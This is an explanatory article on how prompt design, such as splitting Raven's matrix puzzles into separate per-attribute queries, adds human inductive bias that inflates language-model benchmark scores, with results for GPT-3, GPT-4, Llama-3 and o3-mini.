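# Prompt engineering as hidden inductive bias in large language models: entangled prompting, disentangled prompting and self-consistency

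## Inductive bias, prompts and the Raven's matrix test

Prompt engineering is the practice of writing and arranging the input to a large language model, called the prompt, to improve the model's answers. A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Some prompt engineering is just clear wording, but sometimes a person also works out how a problem splits into parts, or how to combine several answers, and writes that into the prompt or into a program that calls the model. This can raise test scores considerably, and the scores tend to be credited to the model even though a person did part of the work. The person's contribution is easier to separate from the model's on a small, fully specified problem. Researchers have tried many ways of prompting on one such problem, the Raven's matrix, a puzzle from a 1938 intelligence test.

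### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model generates text one token at a time. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next token. Because each pick becomes part of the input for later ones, a different early pick can lead to a different final answer.

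How varied the picks are depends on a setting called temperature, written T. If zᵢ is the raw score of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with invented scores, in which a customer-service model has only four possible next tokens:

| Next token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
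| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The raw scores are the same in all three columns. At T = 0.5 the model denies the request about once in a thousand samples, and at T = 2 about once in thirteen. As T approaches zero the top token wins every time. (The formula would divide by zero at T = 0 itself, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the most probable token.)

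A query is one call to the model, with one prompt and one sampled output. At any ordinary temperature, the same prompt can produce different answers, so some techniques query the model several times and take a vote. For runs of that kind, Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Learning to Reason*, tested temperatures on 50 Raven's puzzles and chose 0.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 0.4 for Meta's Llama-3 70B, so the temperature was also tuned to the test. Some newer models no longer let users choose the temperature. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

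### Inductive bias

Suppose someone sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 and has to name the next one. The answer is 8 if the rule is doubling, and 7 if the rule is to add 1, then 2, then 3. Both rules fit the numbers, so whoever answers 8 has relied on something else, perhaps a preference for simple rules or a memory of the powers of two.

An inductive bias is any assumption, beyond the data, that makes a learner prefer some answers or rules over others. A 1995 survey by Gordon and Desjardins of how learning systems choose their biases starts from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. "Bias" is not a criticism here. More data would help a learner that has seen 1, 2, 4, since a fourth number, 7, would rule out doubling. But infinitely many rules would still fit, and a learner with no bias would have no grounds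 for any prediction.

A prompt with a few worked examples puts a language model in the same position. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built deliberately ambiguous prompts. In one of them, every text labeled 1 was a positive film review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on texts where the two readings give different labels, such as a positive restaurant review. GPT-3, the OpenAI model they used, strongly favored sentiment.

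They also tried to push the model towards the less usual reading. Averaged over their tasks, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3 followed that reading in 30.5% of cases when the prompt gave no help. An instruction describing the intended feature added 24 percentage points. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words added about as much, and a short explanation after each example added 34. Examples that settled the ambiguity added only 21. So a few words from someone who knew the intended rule helped at least as much as extra evidence for it. Instructions had little effect where the model had a strong bias towards the other reading, such as sentiment over punctuation, and on the original GPT-3 they had no effect on average. These are old models, and the percentages probably don't carry over to current ones, but the experiment isolates the mechanism well.

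### Where a bias can enter

The classic place is the architecture, meaning the way a network's parts connect. A convolutional network, for example, has a built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and it learns to classify images from less data than a plain network without that assumption. But architecture matters less than people tend to think, at least according to Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. They took 430 small models of four architectures and tuned their starting weights by training them on related tasks first. As a baseline, they also trained networks of the same architectures from random starting weights. In one task the networks had to learn a concept from five examples. From random weights the architectures reached between 64% and 73% accuracy, depending also on whether the input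 was an image or a string of bits. From tuned weights they all landed between 82% and 86%. So one and the same assumption can sit in the wiring or in the weights, and the score alone won't reveal which. (On tasks far from their earlier training, all four architectures did badly.)

For a language model, this makes the training data a second source of inductive bias. The text is data during training, but what remains of it in the weights later biases how the model reads a user's prompt. Si and colleagues saw this effect when they compared two versions of GPT-3 on tasks with pairs of sentences. The original tended to follow surface features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version followed the meaning.

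The prompt is a third source, as the experiment with the reviews illustrates, and the program around the model is a fourth. In the systems that Hydari and Iqbal describe, this program assembles the model's input from instructions, memory and retrieved documents, gives the model tools, parses the output and determines whether to try again. A programmer can build knowledge of the task into any of these steps. For instance, code that queries the model separately about a figure's shape, size and colour relies on the assumption that the three vary independently.

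Only the biases in the prompt and the program deserve to be called "hidden". Architecture and training are part of the model, so a score for the model rightly includes their effects. A prompt comes from outside the model, yet the main results table of Hersche and colleagues lists "GPT-4" beside solvers that other researchers designed for Raven's matrices, with a note that the GPT-4 row reflects the best of several prompting techniques. The paper prints its prompts and compares them in a separate table, but when someone quotes the score without the note, readers can't see that the prompt contributed to it.

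"Hidden inductive bias" is an interpretation of the evidence, not a standard technical term. The same scores could also mean that a good prompt merely states the task properly, as printed instructions do for a person sitting a test. The bias reading seems stronger where the prompt contains something the test-taker would otherwise have had to discover. The term can also mislead, because *Inductive Bias Extraction and Matching for LLM Prompts* (Angel and Ferraro, 2025) uses "inductive bias" to mean the model's own leaning towards certain wordings. Its method puts some of the model's output back into the prompt so that the prompt suits that leaning. The hidden bias discussed here comes instead from a person, who influences the score through the prompt.

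*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two senses in which a system can "generalize", or cope with situations unlike earlier ones. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met. Developer-aware generalization requires that the situations also be new to the system's developer. Only the second measure discounts knowledge that the developer built in. In the extreme case, an engineer works out how to solve a task from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program. The program may then solve new examples of the task, but in Chollet's view the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. ANALOGY, a program that Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, came close to this case.

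A prompt can supply part of the solution, but less than a hard-coded solver does. If a Raven's puzzle is new to the model but the prompt writer already knows which attributes matter and which rules can occur, a correct answer shows system-centric generalization but may not show developer-aware generalization. The model still has to find and apply the rule in each puzzle, whereas fixed-code successors to ANALOGY could do this without a learned model. Chollet also points out that a developer can raise a system's skill with training data as well as built-in knowledge, so a bare prompt would not give a clean measure of ability either.

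### A Raven's matrix in numbers

A Raven's matrix is a 3×3 grid of figures with the last one missing. Hidden rules govern each row, and the test-taker infers them from the two complete rows and chooses the missing figure from a set of candidates. Experiments with language models mostly use RAVEN, a computer-generated collection from 2019 with eight candidates per puzzle, and I-RAVEN, a revision with less predictable wrong answers. In the simplest layout, "center", each cell holds one figure, and only its shape, size and colour (a shade of grey) matter.

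Hu, Storks and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Analogical Reasoning with Pre-Trained Language Models*, turned these puzzles into text. Shape becomes the number of sides, size a decimal for the diameter, and colour a number for the darkness of the shading. A triangle might be (3, 0.8, 60). The following example adapts one from a poster by Hu and colleagues, with some of the sizes changed and the last figure taken out:

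```
row 1: (3, 0.6, 60), (5, 0.6, 70), (4, 0.6, 80)
row 2: (4, 0.5, 60), (3, 0.5, 70), (5, 0.5, 80)
row 3: (5, 0.3, 40), (4, 0.3, 50), ?
```

Each attribute follows one of four rules, independently of the other attributes:

- **Constant**: the value stays the same along the row.
- **Progression**: the value rises or falls along the row in equal steps of 1 or 2.
- **Arithmetic**: the third value is the sum of the first two, or the first minus the second. This rule never applies to shape.
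- **Distribute three**: the same three values turn up in every row, in a different order each time.

In the example, the shapes are 3, 5, 4 in the first row and 4, 3, 5 in the second. They follow the distribute-three rule, and since the last row already has a 5 and a 4, the missing shape is 3. Size is constant along each row, so it stays at 0.3. Colour goes up by one step each time (the encoding multiplies the colour values by ten), so after 40 and 50 the next value is 60. The missing figure is (3, 0.3, 60), a small triangle.

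However, the colours in both complete rows end in 80, so the rule "the third figure always has colour 80" fits them as well as progression does but gives a different answer. To exclude it, a solver has to know or guess what kinds of rule the puzzle's designers allow, so solving the matrix requires an inductive bias, as the sequence 1, 2, 4 did.

Arithmetic puzzles can be more misleading. In one colour puzzle from Hersche and colleagues, which GPT-4 got wrong, the rows are 8, 2, 6 and 1, 0, 1, followed by 8, 7 and a gap. The rule is subtraction, so the answer is 1, but a solver who looked only at the last row would see a countdown and say 6.

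Language models can sometimes solve these puzzles without the first two rows. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3 only the incomplete third row, it chose correctly in 36.8% of center puzzles, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing and 77.2% with all three rows. In a layout with up to nine small figures per cell, it scored 73.0% with the third row alone and 86.4% with the full matrix. Scores in that layout are therefore weak evidence of whether a model has inferred a rule from the earlier rows, which is partly why Hersche and colleagues restricted their tests to center.

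None of these scores measure perception, which the original test also requires. A person taking the test looks at drawings and has to notice what varies before working out how. A model that receives (3, 0.8, 60) skips that first step because it is given the attribute values without error. Hersche and colleagues describe this as an "oracle" for perception, a reasonable choice because it lets them measure reasoning separately. But it makes comparisons with people only approximate, since the human score on center puzzles, 95.6%, comes from people who worked from the drawings after some training on the task.

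Besides replacing vision, the choice of numbers affects accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared their encoding with two others on center puzzles. Drawing each figure as a block of keyboard characters gave 28.2% accuracy at best, and naming each attribute value with a random word gave 51.8%. Ordered numbers gave 77.2%, presumably because a progression from 6 to 7 to 8 is visible in the symbols themselves. A person also has to choose which attributes to encode. Figures in RAVEN have a rotation that no rule uses, and the standard encoding omits it. When Hu and colleagues added it back with random values, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 72.6%.

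## Entangled and disentangled prompting

Entangled prompting puts all the attributes of a puzzle, encoded as numbers, into one prompt. Disentangled prompting asks about each attribute in a separate query, and a program outside the model combines the answers. Hersche and colleagues tested both on the center puzzles of I-RAVEN, where GPT-4 solved 74.8% with entangled prompts and 91.4% with disentangled ones. The model and the puzzles were the same, so the difference comes from how people arranged the questions.

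### Where the terms come from

Hu and colleagues described the technique in 2023, shortly before the terms "entangled" and "disentangled" prompting came into use. It has two steps, "naming" and "decomposition". Naming converts figures into numbers, as described in the previous section. Decomposition splits the puzzle into one small matrix per attribute and gives each its own prompt. Hu and colleagues took the idea of splitting from psychology, since people also handle a complex task by breaking it into independent subtasks. Naming alone produces an entangled prompt, and adding decomposition produces disentangled ones.

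The current names were in use by January 2024. In an appendix to *Probabilistic Abduction for Visual Abstract Reasoning via Learning Rules in Vector-symbolic Architectures*, Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues (2024) used them and matched them to the older terms. The current names later became the names of two prompting strategies in the December 2024 experiment with GPT-4 and Llama-3.

The terms come from research on how neural networks encode images. An encoding is disentangled if changing one feature of the image, such as an object's colour, changes only one small part of the encoding, and entangled if it changes the whole encoding. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) trained 360 networks to encode simple images, then trained 3,600 solvers to work on Raven-like puzzles from those encodings. The solvers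 tended to learn from fewer examples when the encoding was more disentangled. The encoding networks had to separate the features themselves, whereas in disentangled prompting a person separates them before giving the puzzle to the model.

### One puzzle, two prompts

The first puzzle of the previous section, with the answer (3, 0.3, 60), can serve again. In the wording that Hersche and colleagues used for GPT-4, its entangled prompt looks like this:

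```
Complete the Raven's progressive matrix:
Only return the missing numbers!
row 1: (3, 0.6, 60), (5, 0.6, 70), (4, 0.6, 80);
row 2: (4, 0.5, 60), (3, 0.5, 70), (5, 0.5, 80);
row 3: (5, 0.3, 40), (4, 0.3, 50), (
```

The text stops at an open bracket, so the most likely continuation is three numbers. The researchers multiplied size by 0.1 and colour by 10 so that the different scales would help the model distinguish the attributes.

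For the disentangled version, the program sends three prompts with the same instruction. Each contains one attribute, as plain whole numbers. Here they are side by side:

```
shape               size                colour
row 1: 3, 5, 4;     row 1: 6, 6, 6;     row 1: 6, 7, 8;
row 2: 4, 3, 5;     row 2: 5, 5, 5;     row 2: 6, 7, 8;
row 3: 5, 4,        row 3: 3, 3,        row 3: 4, 5,
```

Suppose the model returns 3 for shape, 3 for size and 6 for colour. Each query contained only one attribute, and none contained the eight candidate figures. Ordinary code then combines the values into (3, 3, 6) and counts how many of these values each candidate matches.

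The candidates follow a recipe from Hu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*. It takes the right answer, picks one wrong value for each of three attributes, and forms all eight combinations. If the wrong values here are 5 for shape, 5 for size and 8 for colour, the count comes out as follows:

| Candidate (shape, size, colour) | Values shared with (3, 3, 6) |
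|---|---|
| (3, 3, 6) | 3 |
| (3, 3, 8) | 2 |
| (3, 5, 6) | 2 |
| (5, 3, 6) | 2 |
| (3, 5, 8) | 1 |
| (5, 3, 8) | 1 |
| (5, 5, 6) | 1 |
| (5, 5, 8) | 0 |

The recipe fixes a flaw in the original RAVEN, where each wrong candidate differed from the right one in a single attribute, so the candidate with the most common values was the answer. A network trained on the candidates without the matrix solved 94.2% of RAVEN. The same kind of network solved 14.2% of I-RAVEN, hardly better than guessing.

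Comparing the model's output with the candidates also lets the code choose correctly despite some mistakes. If the model returns 7 for colour, no candidate has that colour, and (3, 3, 6) and (3, 3, 8) tie with two shared values each. The code has to pick one and will be right about half the time. The wrong candidate wins outright only if the model returns 8.

Hu and colleagues had extracted answers differently. They put each candidate y into the empty cell and had GPT-3 calculate how probable the completed text was:

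score(y) = (1/n) · log Pr(text of the matrix completed with y)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and the candidate with the highest score is the answer. With decomposition, each attribute has its own text, and Hersche and colleagues added up the scores. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which is how one combines independent events, so the formula treats the attributes as independent too. OpenAI's later models did not return the necessary probabilities, so the team had to work from the numbers that the models wrote.

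### The independence assumption

Splitting a puzzle in this way makes sense only if each attribute follows its own rule, whatever the other attributes do. Disentangled prompting supplies this assumption, which narrows the search. Shape can follow three rules (arithmetic never applies to it), and size and colour can follow four each. A solver that looks for one explanation of the whole puzzle has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 combinations to consider, while one that takes the attributes one at a time has 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 options. Counting every step size and direction as a separate rule raises these numbers to 567 and 25.

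Even 48 is too low for a solver that has no information about how the puzzles were made, because 48 counts only the cases in which each attribute is independent of the others. Colour might also depend on shape, or size on colour, and the number of such rules is unlimited.

A model given an entangled prompt can still work through the attributes one by one. People routinely do this, and the worked solution in the previous section is an example. In that case the solver itself has decided to split the puzzle, so a correct answer is some evidence that it can make such decisions. A correct answer to a disentangled prompt doesn't provide this evidence, because the person who wrote the program has already split the puzzle.

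Hu and colleagues list this objection among the limitations of their work. They acknowledge that decomposition may be too strong and do part of the reasoning, because nobody could infer from a single puzzle that the attributes are separable. They reply that shape, size and colour are intuitive categories that would serve for many problems, and that they report results without decomposition wherever possible. The second reply is good. The first seems weaker because it defends the list of attributes but not the claim that their rules are unrelated, since shape and colour can be natural categories even in a puzzle where one depends on the other.

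Here is such a puzzle, made up for the purpose:

```
row 1: (3, 0.5, 20), (3, 0.5, 30), (3, 0.5, 50)
row 2: (4, 0.5, 70), (4, 0.5, 30), (4, 0.5, 40)
row 3: (3, 0.5, 60), (3, 0.5, 20), ?
```

The first row consists of triangles, and its colours add (20 + 30 = 50). The second consists of squares, and its colours subtract (70 − 30 = 40). The third row has triangles again, so the missing figure is a triangle with colour 60 + 20 = 80.

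If the triangles in the third row are replaced with squares, the missing colour becomes 60 − 20 = 40. But the colour query is the same for both puzzles, since it contains only the rows 2, 3, 5 and 7, 3, 4, followed by 6, 2 and a gap. No answer to that query is right for both. Using a better model or asking seven times wouldn't help, because the information needed to choose between the answers is in the shape query. An entangled prompt contains that information, although a model might still overlook the connection.

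I-RAVEN has no puzzles like this because its generator draws a rule for each attribute separately, so the independence assumption always holds. A high score with disentangled prompts is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on problems whose parts interact.

Research on image encodings contains a more general version of this point. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a network can't learn to separate the underlying features of unlabeled data without inductive biases. Suppose, for example, that two independent hidden quantities determine each image, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so someone who has only the images can't tell which pair produced them.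 Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels. In the Raven's experiments, the labels come from I-RAVEN's files, and people decide which labels go into which prompt.

Where the assumption holds, the split also keeps noise in one attribute from affecting how the model handles another. Adding a random rotation to every figure lowered GPT-3's score by 4.6 percentage points with entangled prompts, and by 2.2 points when Hu and colleagues gave rotation its own prompt.

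### Small models gain the most

In their appendix, Hu and colleagues report results for I-RAVEN as well as for the original RAVEN. They compared GPT-3 with several sizes of OPT, a family of models from Meta. These are the accuracies on I-RAVEN's center puzzles:

| Model | Parameters | Entangled | Disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million | 37.6% | 60.8% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 59.4% | 81.0% |
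| OPT | 13 billion | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 80.8% | 86.4% |

Disentangled prompts build in one correct assumption made by a person. With them, the OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters did as well on this test as GPT-3 did with entangled prompts, although GPT-3 is more than a hundred times as large. Hu and colleagues suggest that models have something like a limited working memory, which grows with their size, so small models benefit most from smaller tasks.

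The GPT-3 figures are easy to mix up. Hu and colleagues give 77.2% as their main result for center puzzles, whereas Hersche and colleagues list GPT-3 at 86.4%. Both numbers are correct, but they differ in the data set as well as the prompt:

| GPT-3 on center puzzles | Entangled | Disentangled |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| I-RAVEN | 80.8% | 86.4% |

GPT-3 also happened to score 86.4% on the 3×3 grid layout of the original RAVEN with entangled prompts. I-RAVEN was probably easier for GPT-3 than RAVEN because its wrong candidates can differ from the right one in two or three attributes. GPT-3 scored each candidate separately, so it couldn't exploit RAVEN's flaw by finding the most common values among them.

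Hersche and colleagues say they chose the center layout partly because language models find it harder than the grids. They cite scores of 77.2% for center, 78.0% for the 2×2 grid and 86.4% for the 3×3 grid as I-RAVEN results, but all three come from the original RAVEN. On I-RAVEN, GPT-3 solved 80.8% of center puzzles with entangled prompts and only 56.4% and 56.6% in the two grids. Center also scored highest with disentangled prompts, though by a smaller margin. Center is therefore not an especially hard layout for a language model. The error doesn't affect the comparison between prompts, because both kinds were tested on the same puzzles.

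### GPT-4 and Llama-3 on 500 puzzles

For the main experiment, Hersche and colleagues drew 500 center puzzles from I-RAVEN's test set. They tested Llama-3 70B and a June 2023 version of GPT-4, with prompts worded for each model. They left out GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, because it did worse in initial trials. The results below are for predictive answering, in which the model writes the missing values without seeing the candidate answers.

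| Model | Entangled | Disentangled | Unsolved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 91.4% | 126 → 43 |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.0% | 83.2% | 105 → 84 |

Disentangling removed about two thirds of GPT-4's failures and a fifth of Llama's. With 500 puzzles, chance can easily move a score by two or three points, so Llama's four-point gain is less certain than GPT-4's. The gain also depends on the answer format. When the models had to choose from a list of candidates, disentangling added only four points for GPT-4 and nothing for Llama.

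The number of queries behind the entangled scores is uncertain. The 2024 table indicates no voting for them, but *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, lists the same 74.8% and 79.0% with seven prompts per puzzle, which would mean a vote over seven samples. If so, the fair comparison is with the disentangled scores after a vote, 93.2% for GPT-4 and 84.8% for Llama, and the gains would be slightly larger, at 18.4 and 5.8 points.

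Hersche and colleagues also checked how often the models predicted the right value under each rule. For these figures they did take the majority of seven samples:

| Rule | GPT-4, entangled | GPT-4, disentangled | Llama-3, entangled | Llama-3, disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progression | 98.0% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Distribute three | 91.6% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 96.6% |
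| Arithmetic | 27.1% | 73.6% | 31.0% | 45.0% |

Nearly all the improvement is in arithmetic. The other rules were already close to perfect, apart from distribute three for GPT-4. Llama lost 2.7 points on distribute three when it was given one attribute at a time. That is about eleven more errors in roughly 420 cases, estimated from how often the rule occurs in the full test set. The paper does not explain the drop.

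The split may help with arithmetic in particular because an entangled prompt requires the model to pick out every third number before it can notice that the first two add up to the third, and to write three values in one answer. But the experiment also changed the number format. A colour of 8 appears as 80 in the entangled prompt and as 8 in the disentangled one, and a size of 6 appears as 0.6 and as 6. Part of the gain may therefore come from plainer numbers. Hu and colleagues also changed the format along with the split, so their results can't separate the two effects.

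Llama could solve more than 80% of the puzzles while getting less than half of the arithmetic right, partly because many puzzles contain no arithmetic. Hersche, di Stefano and colleagues counted the rules in the full test set of 2,000 center puzzles and found arithmetic 500 times for size and 474 times for colour. That works out at roughly 43% of puzzles with at least one arithmetic attribute.

The comparison with the candidates accounts for much of the rest. If Llama's errors on different attributes are independent, the accuracies in the table imply that all three predicted values are right in about 73% of puzzles, but Llama scored 84.8% with disentangled prompts and voting. The expected score rises to 86% if a wrong value usually matches no candidate, so that the code has to choose between two tied figures and is right half the time. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 87% with all three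 values right and 93% after ties, and its actual score was 93.2%. By these rough estimates, about a tenth of Llama's puzzles seem to count as solved because the candidate list ruled out its wrong value and the code then picked the right figure by luck.

### Rules read from part of the matrix

Even with disentangled prompts, GPT-4 still got 68 values wrong, nearly all of them under the arithmetic rule. Hersche and colleagues looked for a pattern in these errors. Studies of verbal analogies had found that language models, like young children, tend to answer by association, without working out the relation in the source example. In a Raven's matrix this would mean ignoring some of the complete rows. The researchers therefore tested whether each wrong value fitted one of four shortcuts:

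- The two visible values in the last row are equal, and the model repeats them.
- The two values differ, and the model continues with the same step.
- The model copies the second value.
- The last two rows seem to share the same three values, and the model fills in accordingly.

These shortcuts matched 32 of GPT-4's 68 errors and 57 of Llama's 142. The first three shortcuts use only the last row and the fourth uses the last two, so the model could have reached these answers without reading the whole matrix. Some of the matches must be coincidences, because an attribute has at most nine wrong values and the shortcuts often cover two or more of them. GPT-4's other 36 errors fit none of the four shortcuts, and nobody has explained them.

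A more direct check is to remove the complete rows, as Hu and colleagues did in the third-row test described earlier. They also ran GPT-3 with one complete row added. These are the results on the original RAVEN with entangled prompts, for four of the layouts:

| Layout | Third row alone | One complete row added | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 36.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| 2×2 grid | 54.0% | 71.0% | 78.0% |
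| 3×3 grid | 73.0% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Two figures side by side | 14.0% | 38.2% | 54.2% |

On center puzzles, the first complete row raised GPT-3's score by 32 points and the second by only eight more. GPT-3 did use the examples, but got most of the benefit from one of them. The second row can be necessary to identify the rule. Hu, Ma and colleagues give the example of a row with one, two and three circles, which could be a progression or a sum. If the next row has two, three and five circles, only the sum fits both rows. A solver that settles on a rule after one row will be right most of the time but fail on cases like this.

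Disentangled prompts raised the scores even when GPT-3 and the OPT models saw only the third row. Hu and colleagues conclude that decomposition itself carries some prior knowledge of the task. This seems right, because without a complete row to learn from, the model can't have become better at inferring a rule from examples. The split turns (5, 0.3, 40), (4, 0.3, 50) into three short sequences, including 3, 3 and 4, 5. The obvious continuations of these two are 3 and 6, and both happen to be correct. The answer candidates in the original RAVEN can't fully explain the scores, because models also scored above chance on I-RAVEN without any complete row.

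### When the model does the splitting

Reasoning models produce long intermediate reasoning without being prompted to, so they can be used to test whether a person needs to disentangle the prompt. Camposampiero and colleagues gave 500 of the same kind of center puzzles to two such models from January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, using entangled prompts and one query per puzzle. R1 solved 80.6%, while o3-mini solved 86.6% at medium reasoning effort and 92.6% at high effort, almost the same as GPT-4's 93.2% with disentangled prompts and voting.

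The paper interprets this to mean that reasoning models need less inductive bias from the prompt, which is reasonable for o3-mini. At the high setting, it wrote nearly 10,000 tokens per puzzle on average, enough to work through shape, size and colour in turn, and the prompt did not state that the attributes were independent. However, the prompt still identified the puzzle as a Raven's matrix and included only the three attributes that matter.

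The comparison isn't quite even, because the prompts for the reasoning models included the eight candidate answers and GPT-4's did not. This matters most for the arithmetic results. o3-mini got 86.1% of arithmetic attributes right at the high setting, compared with 73.6% for GPT-4. But each attribute has only two values among I-RAVEN's candidates, so a model that picked a candidate at random would get half of them right, while GPT-4 had to produce the exact number.

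## Answer format, worked examples and wording

Whether the prompt contains the candidate answers matters a great deal for GPT-4 and Llama-3. Hersche and colleagues tested both options. In discriminative answering, the model receives the matrix and the eight candidates and picks one by number. In predictive answering, which produced the main results in the previous section, the model writes the missing values from the matrix alone, and code picks the closest candidate.

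| Model | Prompt | Discriminative | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Entangled | 56.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4 | Disentangled | 60.0% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | Entangled | 22.8% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | Disentangled | 22.4% | 83.2% |

With entangled prompts, predictive answering raised GPT-4's score by 19 points and Llama's by 56, and the change itself needs no extra queries. (The entangled predictive scores may already include a vote over seven samples, as the previous section explained. But voting added less than two points to the disentangled scores, so it can't account for much of this.)

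### Choosing an answer or producing one

Here is a discriminative prompt for colour in the first example puzzle, in the wording that Hersche and colleagues used:

```
row 1: 6, 7, 8;
row 2: 6, 7, 8;
row 3: 4, 5,

Select the correct Answer from the following list
Answer #0: 6    Answer #1: 8    Answer #2: 6    Answer #3: 6
Answer #4: 8    Answer #5: 8    Answer #6: 6    Answer #7: 8

Solution: The correct answer is Answer #
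```

The list contains only two different values because the method for generating the candidates allows one wrong value per attribute. Four of the answers are right, and any of them is acceptable because the code uses only the value. The code then looks for the candidate that matches the values chosen for shape, size and colour.

Random guessing would get each attribute right half the time and solve one puzzle in eight. Llama solved 22.4%. If its errors on the three attributes were independent, it chose the right value about 61% of the time (the cube root of 0.224). Without the list, and with a vote over seven samples, the same model wrote the exact value for about 90% of attributes. Choosing between two values should be easier than producing the right one unaided, so the list was apparently Llama's main difficulty. The labels may have made this worse, because they are small whole numbers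 like the values.

In discriminative answering, the model must find the rule, apply it, compare the result with the list and return the right label. Predictive answering leaves the comparison and the label to a few lines of code. A wrong predicted value also does less harm, since it often leads only to a tie. If the model instead picks a wrong value from the list, a wrong candidate matches all three chosen values and wins outright. This may partly explain why disentangling helped so little in the discriminative format.

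Hersche and colleagues also give a psychological reason for preferring predictive answering. People usually work out what the missing figure should look like before they search for the closest candidate, and a prompt without candidates makes the model work in the same order. This inductive bias about method suits Raven's matrices because the rules fully determine the answer. It would not suit a question like "Which of these eight paintings is the most cheerful?", which nobody can answer before seeing the paintings.

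The scores don't show how much of the benefit comes from the human order and how much from leaving the comparison to code. An experiment could separate the two by having the model write its values first and then showing it the list in a second query. Newer models seem to handle the list, which was also in o3-mini's prompts.

### Sixteen solved puzzles

A prompt can also begin with solved examples. Hersche and colleagues drew 16 at random from I-RAVEN's training set and replaced any that had the same matrix as the test puzzle. The examples contained answers but no reasoning steps. These are the results with disentangled prompts and predictive answering:

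| Model | Samples per query | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 91.4% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4 | 7, with a vote | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 1 | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 7, with a vote | 84.8% | 85.0% |

GPT-4 failed on 73 puzzles instead of 43, and the loss was about as large with voting. With examples, Llama solved eight more puzzles without voting but only one more with voting, so its gain could easily be due to chance.

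In theory, examples help by ruling things out. An ideal learner would weigh each possible rule like this:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

The first factor on the right is how plausible the rule seemed beforehand, which is the learner's inductive bias. The second is zero for any rule that the examples contradict. If two rules fit all the examples equally well, the second factor is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on the bias.

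Real models may keep following a rule even when some examples contradict it. In an experiment with ambiguous prompts, Si and colleagues replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the less usual rule. An ideal learner would then always have followed that rule, but the instruction-trained version of GPT-3 followed it in 51.6% of cases.

The size of the effect depended on the rule. In one task with pairs of sentences, the intended rule was whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. The clarifying examples raised GPT-3's agreement with this rule from 28.7% to 66.0%, and replacing the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words raised it to 95.5%. When the rule was whether the two sentences shared the same words, clarifying examples raised agreement by 13 points and meaningful labels slightly lowered it. Si and colleagues suggest that examples may work partly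 by helping the model recognize a task it learned in training. On this view, examples help less when the rule is one that people are unlikely to ask about.

Sixteen solved Raven's puzzles contain information about the rules. For instance, they would show that the third figure doesn't always have colour 80. If the training set has the same mix of rules as the test set, about four of the 16 would show arithmetic in colour. But arithmetic was almost the only rule GPT-4 had left to learn. The paper does not explain why the score fell. Perhaps the 48 extra rows of numbers made it harder for the model to use the three rows that mattered.

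The layout of the examples may also have affected the result. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. Hersche and colleagues give results for only one set-up, with 16 examples, so GPT-4's drop in accuracy doesn't show that solved puzzles are harmful in general.

### Wording that suits the model

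Hersche and colleagues found that the line "Only return the missing number" slightly helped GPT-4 and hurt Llama, so they worded the prompts separately for each model. People usually find wording that suits a model by trial and error. Angel and Ferraro instead let the model write part of the prompt.

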